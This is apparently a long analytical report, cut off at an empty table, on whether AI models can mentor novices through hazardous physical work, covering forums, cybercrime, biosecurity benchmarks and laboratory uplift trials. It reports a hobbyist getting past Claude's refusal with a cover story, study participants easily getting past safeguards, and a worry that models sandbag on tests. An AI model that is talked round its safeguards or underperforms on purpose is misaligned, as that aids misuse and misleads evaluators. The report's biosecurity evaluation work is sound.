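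These figures probably overstate how well remote help would work for someone building a physical object. An Apache user could copy the exact error message into a question, and the helper often ran the same program. Home-built machines differ from one another, and a written description or photograph may leave out whatever went wrong. The Apache users also weren't beginners, since even those who seldom posted questions had almost two years' experience with the program on average.

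Most Apache users never asked the group anything. It received about 400 questions a month when perhaps 800,000 people ran websites with the program. Lakhani and von Hippel could not tell whether the others found what they needed in books and archives or were too intimidated to post.

### Mentors for beginners

Answering questions helps only people who know what to ask. Many open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve, therefore set aside easy first tasks for newcomers. *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?* (2023) found that beginners still struggled with these tasks. It identified 14 kinds of difficulty and 18 kinds of expert help. Experts sometimes pointed out which part of a program a beginner needed to change. They also reviewed beginners' changes, explained the limitations of those changes and suggested improvements. One expert told newcomers to start on something,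 adding, "we'll guide you from there".

A reviewer who reads submitted code can see mistakes that its author missed. The fusion forum's rules have a somewhat similar effect, but this kind of help works much better for software because a beginner can send all of their work over the internet.

Wikipedia goes further and gives new editors a mentor before they look for one. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) describes a system in which experienced editors volunteer as mentors and each newcomer gets one on registering. Newcomers' questions appear on the mentor's discussion page, where other people can read them. Mentors can also consult written guidance on how to give a helpful answer.

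Less formal arrangements can also work for people with no technical background. *Beyond the Prank* (2026) reports interviews with "scambaiters", volunteers who waste the time of fraudsters posing as technical support. One was using the first computer they had ever owned. Participants credited informal mentors, support from other members, and tools the community had already built, which remove the need for newcomers to learn some of the skills. One long forum thread also collects advice for beginners.

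In biology, Jia and colleagues cite amateurs as well as graduates in their case about basic laboratory skills. Their examples are community laboratories, teenagers who have worked at home, and the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year. But the competition students work in teams with supervisors, and a community laboratory is useful partly because of the other people in it. Many of these amateurs had help, as the graduates did, and there is no count of those who tried and gave up.

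### How an answer becomes a document

A public answer helps the person who asked and anyone who later has the same problem and can find the answer. Companies stored and indexed the Apache group's conversations, so a user could search for a diagnosis that someone else had received years earlier. When a member rewrites the most common answers as a general guide, the interactive troubleshooting becomes explicit knowledge that a stranger can use without reading the original exchange.

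Archives cover common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose that a forum has received 1,000 questions and that 61% of them got a public reply, as in the Apache records. If a particular fault lies behind one question in 100, the chance that the archive contains at least one reply about it is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.61)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

If only one question in 10,000 concerns the fault, the chance is about 6%. With 100,000 questions, the chance for this rare fault also reaches 99.8%. Large communities therefore produce written accounts of even unusual failures, while a small or secretive hobby may never collect enough questions. This calculation assumes that every reply is correct, but the Apache ratings show that some were not.

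Readers of an archive also have to find the right answer, which means recognising their problem in somebody else's words, and a beginner may not know which words to search for. On a live forum, an expert reads the question and recognises the problem, sometimes from a detail that a less experienced helper would miss. A language model trained on such archives could do much of this matching, because the learner can describe the problem clumsily and still get a relevant reply.

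Some help never reaches the archive. About one Apache question in six received only private replies, which may have solved the problem but left nothing for others to learn from. An archive can also weaken the forum that supplies it. The Apache experts read questions because they were still learning, and Lakhani and von Hippel expected fewer to do so as the program matured and left less to learn. They quote the developer of an email program whose testers were leaving his mailing list because the program now worked so well that they no longer needed to read the list.

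Revill and Jefferson, who studied tacit knowledge and bioterrorism, concluded that information technology had partly eroded such knowledge. Forums are very good at collecting relational knowledge, which could be written down but hasn't been. They help much less with manual skills, although a learner who knows what usually goes wrong can at least practise the right thing.

### Trust on cybercrime forums

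Criminals organise help in much the same way, but learners have less reason to trust it. *Understanding eWhoring* (2019) examined a forum for a fraud in which offenders pose as other people in sexual chats. Newcomers could read free tutorials, buy guides, post questions or pay for private tuition. Members gave each other reputation scores, and some apparently expected a good score in return for a free tutorial. Others copied tutorials from elsewhere, presumably also to improve their scores. One member accused a writer of having no experience and giving false information.

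The fusion forum partly solves this problem by requiring members to prove that they have succeeded before they gain any standing. Fraudsters can hardly do the same, because they would have to publish their names, faces and full results. Reputation scores on fraud forums measure whether readers liked a tutorial, which doesn't mean it works, especially when many of the readers are beginners too. Stenersen found the same weakness on jihadist forums.

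Criminals who lack a skill can also pay someone who has it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe how sales of hard-to-use cybercrime tools created a second market in helping customers run them. Sellers later found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the service. This spared customers the troubleshooting, but they learned nothing and had to trust the seller to deliver.

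Status on these forums still depends partly on technical skill. Experienced members look down on "skids", beginners who use other people's tools without understanding them, and often mock their attempts in public. Open-source projects that want new contributors try hard to avoid this. A beginner on a crime forum who fears ridicule may not ask for help, and so may miss the most useful part of membership.

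### Turning to AI

The best-known hobbyist to learn with an AI model is Hudhayfa Nazoordeen, a 20-year-old mathematics student who built a version of the fusion device in San Francisco in the summer of 2024. Core Memory's *A Young Man Used AI to Build A Nuclear Fusor* presents Claude, Anthropic's model, as his main guide. He had never worked on an electrical project before, but he finished the device in four weeks for about $2,000.

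Nazoordeen had many helpers besides Claude. He read the hobbyists' forum and contacted dozens of people who had tried to build the device. He then gave Claude this correspondence, so some of its advice may have come from people who had done the work. Orwig reports in *A 20 year-old built a nuclear fusion prototype in his home* that Nazoordeen also asked friends and roommates for help and travelled to talk to experts in person. He had spent part of that summer helping to build wooden houses and later used the practical skills he learned there on the device.

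The device Nazoordeen finished in those four weeks did not achieve fusion, and Oswalt and McMillan were children, so it is misleading to compare his four weeks with Oswalt's year or McMillan's four years. According to Core Memory, he later offered some evidence during a 36-hour livestream that his device had worked. A physicist at Columbia University told Orwig that the average student could not have done what he did. Nazoordeen particularly valued Claude for telling him when an idea was dangerous. This is part of a mentor's job, but Claude could warn him only about ideas he described to it.

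Hughes and colleagues offer much broader evidence, although it comes from criminals. They collected 97,895 discussions related to AI from cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, analysed about 3,200 of them closely, and later added material up to July 2026. They found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded in learning or in making working tools with chatbots sold as having no restrictions. Most beginners got more use out of programs other people had written.

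Skilled members benefited more, using AI to check errors and write routine code much as they had used search engines and programmers' help sites before. One user explained that people who don't understand the basics can't tell which part of their code has broken, and so struggle even to ask a chatbot to fix it. Both human and AI helpers depend on the learner's description of the problem, and describing it well takes some skill.

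From January 2026, many forum members began using Claude for ordinary programming. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results from AI tools, and more members reported that projects they had built with AI were hard to maintain. Many also wanted more from a forum than answers. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers valued company and belonging as much as knowledge, and one member objected to AI-written posts because he came "for human interaction".

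*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) found a similar pattern on a forum about fraud. Most of the talk about AI concerned the early stages, when people gather tools and skills. Only 8 mentions of AI, out of more than 1,000 posts or other events, concerned the stages when they commit the fraud and take out the money. The results only partly support the common claim that AI lets more people into cybercrime. But people can use AI in a crime without mentioning it on a forum.

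A more serious limitation of forum studies is that the people whom AI helps most may be the least visible in them, because a beginner who gets every answer from a model has no reason to post a question. Hughes and colleagues accept that successful users may keep quiet and that closed groups may behave differently. But they argue that if AI had made a large difference, members would by now be selling tools and guides that exploit it, as they have done with earlier technologies. This is a fair argument against a large change on the open forums they studied, but it hardly applies to a person who works alone and sells nothing.

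A move to private conversations could also leave fewer new human answers in the archive for future learners and models to learn from. When a model solves a learner's problem, the diagnosis usually goes unpublished, like the private emails in the Apache study. Members of some cybercrime forums already complain of machine-written posts that add little and of falling traffic, which they blame on AI summaries in search results.

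### The cost of hiding an aim

Oswalt's success led to a visit from two FBI agents, who checked his house for radiation and left. He had already described the project publicly, so the visit took little more than a Saturday morning. A person with a harmful aim could not risk such a visit, post regular reports with a photograph, or invite an expert home to inspect the work.

Someone working in secret can still read the archives without asking questions, so secrecy does little to keep them from learning about common faults. It mainly hinders them when a failure is unusual and they need somebody to look at the particular case.

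Suppose a failure has eight equally likely causes, and each of three facts about the project would rule out half of the remaining causes. A learner who shares all three gets a single diagnosis. A learner who dares to share only one gets four possible causes, and testing them one at a time takes 2.5 attempts on average. The extra attempts take time and money, and for a group under surveillance each one is another chance of being discovered, as Kenney found with militants' rehearsals.

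A cover story can be worse than saying nothing, because the helper may give advice that suits the learner's invented project but is bad for the real one. It may also fail, as it did for Nazoordeen, a hobbyist who pretended to be building a freezer after Claude at first gave him little information. Claude did help him in the end.

Secrecy hinders people less when the task is ordinary. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals who benefited from AI mostly used it for general programming, which millions of people do lawfully and without raising suspicion. The more a harmful project consists of routine work, the less its author has to hide when asking for help. This is one reason to worry about SecureBio's claim that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills.

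Members of a crime forum can discuss their aims with each other because everyone there has something to hide, but they trust each other less than hobbyists do because they cannot easily check who is advising them. A lone attacker who avoids even these forums has neither the open discussion available to hobbyists nor the guarded discussion available to criminals.

A chatbot lets this person ask for help without other members watching. But the company that runs it may be able to read the conversation, and Hughes and colleagues point out that police could use chatbots to monitor offenders. The chatbot may also refuse to help if the person describes the project honestly, and if they lie, it will diagnose the problem as poorly as a human helper misled in the same way. Running a model on their own computer avoids the company's attention, but forum members found such models slower and much less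 useful than the leading commercial ones.

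## Can a language model do a mentor's work? Evidence from questions and planning tasks

The forum members who complained about chatbots were using them on their own projects, where nobody else could check the advice. AI companies and biosecurity researchers test models under more controlled conditions. They ask a model questions that experts have already answered, or have people write a plan with its help and get experts to mark it. Of the parts of a mentor's work, they have tested diagnosing failures most. They also have some evidence of how well models choose sources, catch errors and judge what to try next. Written answers can't test demonstration, and in nearly all of these studies nobody had to carry out the advice by hand.

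### Diagnosing failures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score models. The best-known one for laboratory troubleshooting is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a company report on a new model's abilities and risks, describes the test as 322 questions written by virologists, who reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets the point only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. That report describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which need an image.

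The 36 virologists who took the test averaged about 22%. They could use any resource except language models and colleagues, whom they would normally ask for help.

The experts' score of 22% greatly understates their knowledge, mainly because a question is marked correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. Suppose a question has six statements, each judged independently. A person who judges 78% of statements correctly gets all six right on only 22% of questions (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.22), while a model that judges 92% correctly gets all six right on 61%. The marking therefore widens a gap of 14 percentage points to nearly 40. The model still has a large advantage, since it makes only about a third as many mistakes on individual statements.

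OpenAI has three other tests of this kind. The first, built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covers tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some should be answerable only by someone who knows people in the field or tracks down a paper's authors, and others only by someone who has tried the procedure. Most of this is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, since a question with a written answer can't test knowledge that nobody can write down. OpenAI compares models with a consensus baseline of 80%, the score experts get when their most common answer counts as the group's answer. Its earlier system cards also gave a baseline of 63%, the score of a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile. The lower figure is closer to what one good mentor could offer, because a panel's vote cancels out many individual mistakes.

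For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps so that a model could not answer by recalling the original. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing the resulting failure. ProtocolQA Open-Ended instead inserts glaring errors into well-known published procedures.

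| Test | Human baseline | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% (80th percentile) | 56% | 63% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% (consensus) | 63% | 90% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36% (80th percentile) | 48% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% (80th percentile) | 41% | 45% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions, and a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the answer. The last column therefore counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper bound. On the tacit-knowledge set, the two scores imply that the model declined about 16 of the 60 questions and answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or 86%. That is above the consensus baseline, though the model may have declined the harder questions.

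GPT-6 Astra beat the expert baseline on the unpublished procedures and fell short of it on the published ones. If models could only repeat text they had seen, we would expect the opposite. This is weak evidence, though, because different people wrote the two sets, and the baselines came from only 12 scientists for the unpublished set and 19 for the published one. OpenAI also thinks that its tacit-knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates good models from better ones.

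The newest score comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, excluding questions it refused. It scored about the same on a revised version that makes answers harder to guess from the way a question is built, so the high scores are unlikely to come only from such guessing. But the model did worse than its predecessor on two other biology benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that its results on OpenAI's own troubleshooting-level tests also fell slightly, and worries that models may recognise such tests and deliberately underperform.

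### What an expert's question leaves out

Whoever writes a troubleshooting question already knows the answer. The TroubleshootingBench scientists chose a mistake and then described its result. Their description therefore contains the evidence needed for a diagnosis, in an expert's words, without the irrelevant details a beginner might have reported instead. The question also reveals that something has gone wrong.

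A learner has to do that part alone and, like the Glasgow physicists, may not notice the mistake. A learner who does see a failure may not know which of their observations matter. An experienced mentor overcomes this by looking at the work or asking questions.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that a learner notices a failure 60% of the time, describes it well enough half the time, gets a correct diagnosis from a good description 60% of the time, and carries out the remedy properly 70% of the time. The chance of fixing the failure is

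0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.13

A benchmark measures only the third number. A model that scored 100% would raise the learner's chance to 21%. A model that was no better at diagnosis, but whose questions made 90% of descriptions usable, would raise it to 23%. A test that marks a single reply to a complete question may overstate how well a model helps a confused learner. It also doesn't measure how well the model asks questions, which is one of the ways it could help.

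Images narrow the gap a little, since a photograph can show something the learner would never have thought to mention. But benchmark writers choose their images too. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* criticizes existing tests for using charts and pictures selected for scientific papers, while ordinary laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images. In November 2026, the company introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which the model must interpret raw results.

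Another new test removes the learner. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in real life. The model had to design the work, operate the instruments, interpret the data and recover from mistakes without further guidance. This tests noticing, but things can go wrong in a simulation only in ways the software allows for. The simulated laboratory was also advanced and well equipped, and work can fail in more varied ways in a beginner's workplace.

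### Novices with and without a model

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues, most of them from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave difficult computer-based biology tasks to novices, people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some participants could use only the internet, with AI search features switched off, while others also had several leading models from 2025 and could compare the models' answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

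In the study, ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without models.

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The headline result is that they were 4.16 times as accurate, but its confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, so the multiplier has the same problem as the one in Gill's study of offenders. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. On the Virology Capabilities Test, accuracy rose from 5% to 28%, compared with 22% for the experts. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score.

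That is a large improvement, but from a very low start. Ticking statements at random would score about 6% on a virology question with four statements and 0.1% on one with ten, so novices with a search engine were doing little better than guessing. Most of the novices were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist with hard questions. Only ten people answered the written questions, so the results depend a good deal on who those ten were. Some participants had already tested language models, which most beginners haven't.

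Models working alone often beat novices using them. On a molecular biology benchmark, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. On another biology benchmark, the scores were 61% and 42%. On average, the people seem to have made the models' answers worse. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, where assisted novices scored 28% and the best model 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversation helps more with open-ended problems, but a few participants found the test's questions posted in full online, which could also explain the novices' higher score.

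This gap would not be reassuring if the only task were to answer questions, because a novice could paste in the question and copy the reply. In a laboratory, the model depends on a person to do the work and report back, and that person does not get the full benefit of what the model knows. The study probably understates this loss, because participants started with an expert's well-written question and did not have to describe a failure of their own.

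The results suggest that models can also do several other parts of a mentor's work, including choosing sources. On one long virology task, the researchers gave every participant the most relevant scientific paper, and having a model no longer helped. Participants without a model scored 58% and those with one scored 53%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues think this is because nobody had to search for the right source. If so, choosing among sources was a large part of what the models did for people on that task. The result is shaky, since the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models had to find the relevant literature themselves.

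The models also seem to have helped participants catch mistakes. A computer analysis found signs of a corrected major error 37 percentage points more often in answers from participants who had a model, although the uncertainty range is wide, from 6 to 67 points. Yet only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help, while 35% named explanations of concepts. People may be poor judges of which help improves their work, so asking them what a model did for them is a weak way to measure uplift.

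Participants with models expressed more confidence, gratitude and frustration than those without. Confidence helps sustain effort, but it is not always justified. When participants with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally sure participants without models.

The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting past safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. The researchers found only that these participants showed no sign of difficulty in their written responses, which is a weaker result. At least one of the benchmarks excludes explicitly hazardous material, so it also gave the models less reason to refuse than a request for help with a weapon would.

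### Whether beginners can judge the advice

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that beginners can't tell good AI advice from bad, which would seem to rule out results like these. Her article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, goes further, arguing that even error-free instructions from a model would be explicit knowledge, and would not give the user manual skill or the experience to adapt them to local conditions. Experts can judge the advice better, but they would still have to test it in the laboratory.

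The first part of this objection fails on written questions. A novice who is right 5% of the time does much better by trusting a model that is right 50% of the time, and doesn't need to understand why the model is right. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Many tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models' answers. Comparing models is a crude check that requires no expertise. If the models disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because models trained on similar text may share the same mistake.

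The objection is stronger for a long project. Suppose the project depends on ten separate pieces of advice, each with a 90% chance of being right. All ten will be right only about 35% of the time, and a beginner who can't tell which one is wrong may change something that was fine. The overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues measured makes this worse, since people rarely recheck something they are sure about.

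Physical results can replace some of this judgment, as they did for the laser builders and the Norwegian attacker. This works best when failures are quick to appear and inexpensive. If bad advice becomes apparent only after months of work, or produces something that looks right, a beginner can't learn from it in time. Visible failures also don't help people who ignore them, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

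The second part of the objection, about hands and local conditions, is one that no written test can settle.

### Counting mistakes in a plan

Troubleshooting questions cover one failure at a time, but a mentor has to see how a whole project fits together. Anthropic tests this with planning trials, in which participants write a detailed plan for a piece of virology work, with a model or with only the internet. Experts then count the plan's critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to stop it from working. Anthropic ran one such trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026, and a second built around a catastrophic scenario.

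*Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the company's findings, reports that plans in the virology trial averaged 11.6 critical failures when written with only the internet, 6.5 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Plans written with Mythos Preview therefore had nearly two-thirds fewer critical failures than those written with only the internet, but the typical plan still would not have worked.

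Averages like these are hard to convert into a chance of success, which depends on how many plans have no critical failures. If critical failures occurred at random, following a Poisson distribution, the share of plans with none would be e⁻ᵐ, where m is the average number per plan. That gives about one plan in 109,000 with the internet alone, one in 670 with Opus 4.6 and one in 74 with Mythos Preview. Real planners differ in ability, so a few very good ones could produce sound plans far more often. Still, the calculation shows that a model can greatly increase the small number of sound plans even when nearly all plans have critical failures.

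Evaluating a plan on paper also leaves out the chance to correct it. Someone who tried to carry it out would run into some of the failures and could ask the model about each one, so four critical failures might lead to four rounds of troubleshooting rather than end the project. That depends on whether the failures are visible and how long each round takes. Experts can also be wrong about what is critical, as the laser builders found with the part that supposedly needed great precision.

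Small samples are another weakness. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants, and one or two talented planners can noticeably change the average of a group that small.

### Judging what to try next

Companies also rely on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous help from a model and experts rate how useful it was. *Section 2*, another summary of the company's evaluations, reports that more than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview this way and gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for how much it added. The experts found that the model saved them meaningful time but did not reliably offer new insights. It had trouble telling workable approaches from unworkable ones and tended to suggest complicated plans over practical ones.

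This was Checkhov's main job in Glasgow, so it looks like a real gap in the model's work as a mentor. Anthropic has relied heavily on that gap persisting. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, notes that most of the company's case for keeping that model below its higher chemical and biological danger level rested on the model's weak strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance in red-teaming. Such ratings are subjective and can change quickly with the next model or with a tester who is better at getting help from the model.

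OpenAI tried something similar for GPT-6.2 Astra. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a version without safeguards, asking short, open-ended questions like those of someone who lacked specialist knowledge. They concluded, in a passage Turner quotes, that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. This is reassuring about novel weapons, but a beginner repeating known work needs a mentor to tell them which existing approach they are least likely to fail at, and a model could be good at that without having any original ideas.

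OpenAI has also begun to measure scientific judgement more directly. It collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. Using unpublished results is clever because the model can't have read the answers, but 21 results are too few to support strong conclusions. A model with a true success rate of 70% could easily score anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

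An experiment from the previous year shows more, because the model received results from its suggestions. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to improve a routine and harmless laboratory method. GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations at a time on one part of the method. Human scientists tested them and gave the model the best results before it proposed the next batch. After five rounds and 44 variations, the scientists retested the most promising candidates. They answered the model's clarifying questions but did not suggest ideas.

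The complete method was 79 times as efficient as the original, but most of the gain did not come from learning from results. The five rounds of revision improved their part of the method 2.6-fold. The best variation from these rounds was in the fifth, and it used a combination that OpenAI had not seen in earlier laboratory methods. The model also suggested 13 changes to a second part, in a single round with no feedback, and the best of these produced a 36-fold gain. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a model can propose useful changes, and weaker evidence that it can revise them after failures.

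The conditions were unusually favorable to the model. Each test took a day or two, and success was measured by a simple count. Trained scientists did the manual work and reported the results accurately, so nobody had to notice a subtle failure or describe it in words. Even so, many of the variations that looked best in the first screening did less well when the scientists repeated them. The scientists had first tried each variation only once, so some had scored well partly by luck. A beginner without Checkhov's patience would be more likely to accept a lucky result and build on it.

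The study also didn't compare the model with an experienced scientist given the same number of attempts, or with variations picked at random from a sensible list. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much the model's judgement contributed to the 79-fold gain. Much of the gain could have come from an obvious improvement that nobody had looked for.

The team then had a robot that could follow instructions in ordinary language carry out two versions of the method. The version that worked better for the human scientists also worked better for the robot, and the improvement was nearly as large (2.1-fold, compared with 2.4-fold for the scientists). But the robot's absolute yields were about a tenth of theirs. OpenAI thinks the robot may have missed some of the nuances of handling the material by hand.

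## Laboratory trials of novices with AI help

A novice following an AI model's instructions is in much the same position as OpenAI's robot, because even good advice has to be carried out without trained hands. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest test of this in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave about half of them AI models as well as the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models made no clear difference to how many people finished the work, although they seemed to help with parts of it.

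### Novices without a teacher

About four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates. Half had a background in biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received hourly pay and a completion bonus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

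Participants had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring liquids, and the last was another kind of measurement. The middle three, which the organisers called the core tasks, were cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), DNA assembly and the production of a harmless virus. For each task, the organisers stated only the result they wanted. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. Staff watched for safety but gave no technical advice.

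The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen questions about dangerous biology. The internet group had search engines, papers, textbooks, videos and forums, but no AI tools. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the statistician assigned the groups.

Both groups could read forums but not post on them, and the organisers also blocked email and messaging, so nobody could ask another person for help. The internet group had written text, video and archives of old answers. The AI group had all of these and could also talk to a model. The trial therefore measured what talking to a model added to static information. Nobody had a human mentor, so the trial can't show how a model compares with one, or how many of the people who failed would have succeeded with a mentor's help.

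A law-abiding beginner outside the trial could ask someone for help, so the model's advantage over their other resources would probably be smaller. The rules are more realistic for someone who needs to hide their work, though even that person could study in the evenings, which the organisers did not allow.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, provided part of the money. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Kathleen Vogel, who studied the Soviet bioweapons laboratories, also sat on the board.

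### What the models changed

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the trial, includes the success rate for each task:

| Task | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Final measurement | 10% | 7% |
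| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

On the trial's main measure, shown in the last row, four people in the AI group and five in the internet group succeeded. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. Far fewer people finished than the organisers had planned for, so the trial had too little statistical power to detect a moderate benefit reliably.

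Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people could do a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28% could do it with AI as well, though anything from 15% to 52% would fit the data. The analysis put the chance of at least some benefit at 85.5%. The researchers added it after the planned comparison had proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight, but it is a better guide to the size of the effect than a difference of one person.

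The clearest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and chance would produce a gap at least that large 2.5% of the time. This comparison is less reliable because people who were doing badly may have stopped coming, and the models could have affected who did. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

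People with AI were more likely to start each task and got further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but the final step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. Early progress is still useful in itself, because people who begin can learn from failed attempts, and those who reach the later steps might finish with another month.

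### How the internet group managed

More than half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, using videos, a stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer to manage it alone, because beginners usually learn cell culture from someone in person. It requires careful handling and the ability to see whether the cells are healthy. The result supports Jia and colleagues' estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, and it counts against the idea that somatic tacit knowledge always requires a teacher.

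Five people in the internet group finished all three core tasks with neither a model nor a mentor. Based on the percentages in the table, 14 people in that group succeeded at DNA assembly and nine at virus production. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, fewer than two people would have managed both on average. The successes were concentrated in a few participants, who were presumably more able or more persistent. People who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning did better at cell culture, at least in the internet group. Readers can learn very little from averages about unusually able or persistent people, who matter most if many would-be attackers try and only a few need to succeed.

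However, the organisers had removed some difficult parts of the work. Participants didn't have to obtain the materials or set up the laboratory. Some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents, and participants did them separately rather than as one project. In DNA assembly, they could submit samples every day and get test results within 24 hours, which resembles the feedback that the Nth Country physicists got on their ideas.

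The eight weeks also amounted to only 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. Jia and colleagues estimate that learning to carry out a written procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. The low completion rates are therefore consistent with their view that these are ordinary skills that take time, but equally with the view that most people would never acquire them alone. A longer trial could have shown which view is right.

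### Watching somebody do it

Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. The AI group used the models more than any one website, averaging 23 prompts a day, but kept going back to videos. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys some laboratory skills better than text does.

Comparing YouTube's rating with each model's separately may understate how much the models helped together, because participants had several to choose from. People may also misjudge what helped them, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' study. Still, the internet group did respectably without AI, and video is a plausible reason. Kenney's and Stenersen's low opinion of online learning may no longer hold for ordinary skills that thousands of people have filmed.

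Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with AI came to think that it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment seems to have been with the models rather than the tasks.

Some of the novices may have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, so the model had to rely on a written description from someone who might not know what to look for. Yet people who sent more images did no better at cell culture, and those who used the models more heavily did not clearly do better either. People who are struggling tend to ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit from using the models.

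In a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, suggested that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, and that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Both would mean that the trial underestimated what the models could do for a practised user. He added that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate the benefit of AI. The missing filters, which an ordinary user would have had to get round, could have inflated the benefit.

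### Bad advice or unskilled hands

DNA assembly was the one task at which people with AI did slightly worse than people without it. From the original records, it looked as though nearly everyone in the AI group who started the task had the right plan, but about four-fifths of them failed to carry it out in the lab. Of the 77 people in the group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people succeeded.

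In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a different account based on participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the requests had contained the right components along with several wrong ones. The notebooks recorded which components each person used in their final attempt. Twenty-seven people used a combination that could not have worked, and four more had the right components but chose the wrong method.

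| What happened in the AI group | People |
|---|---|
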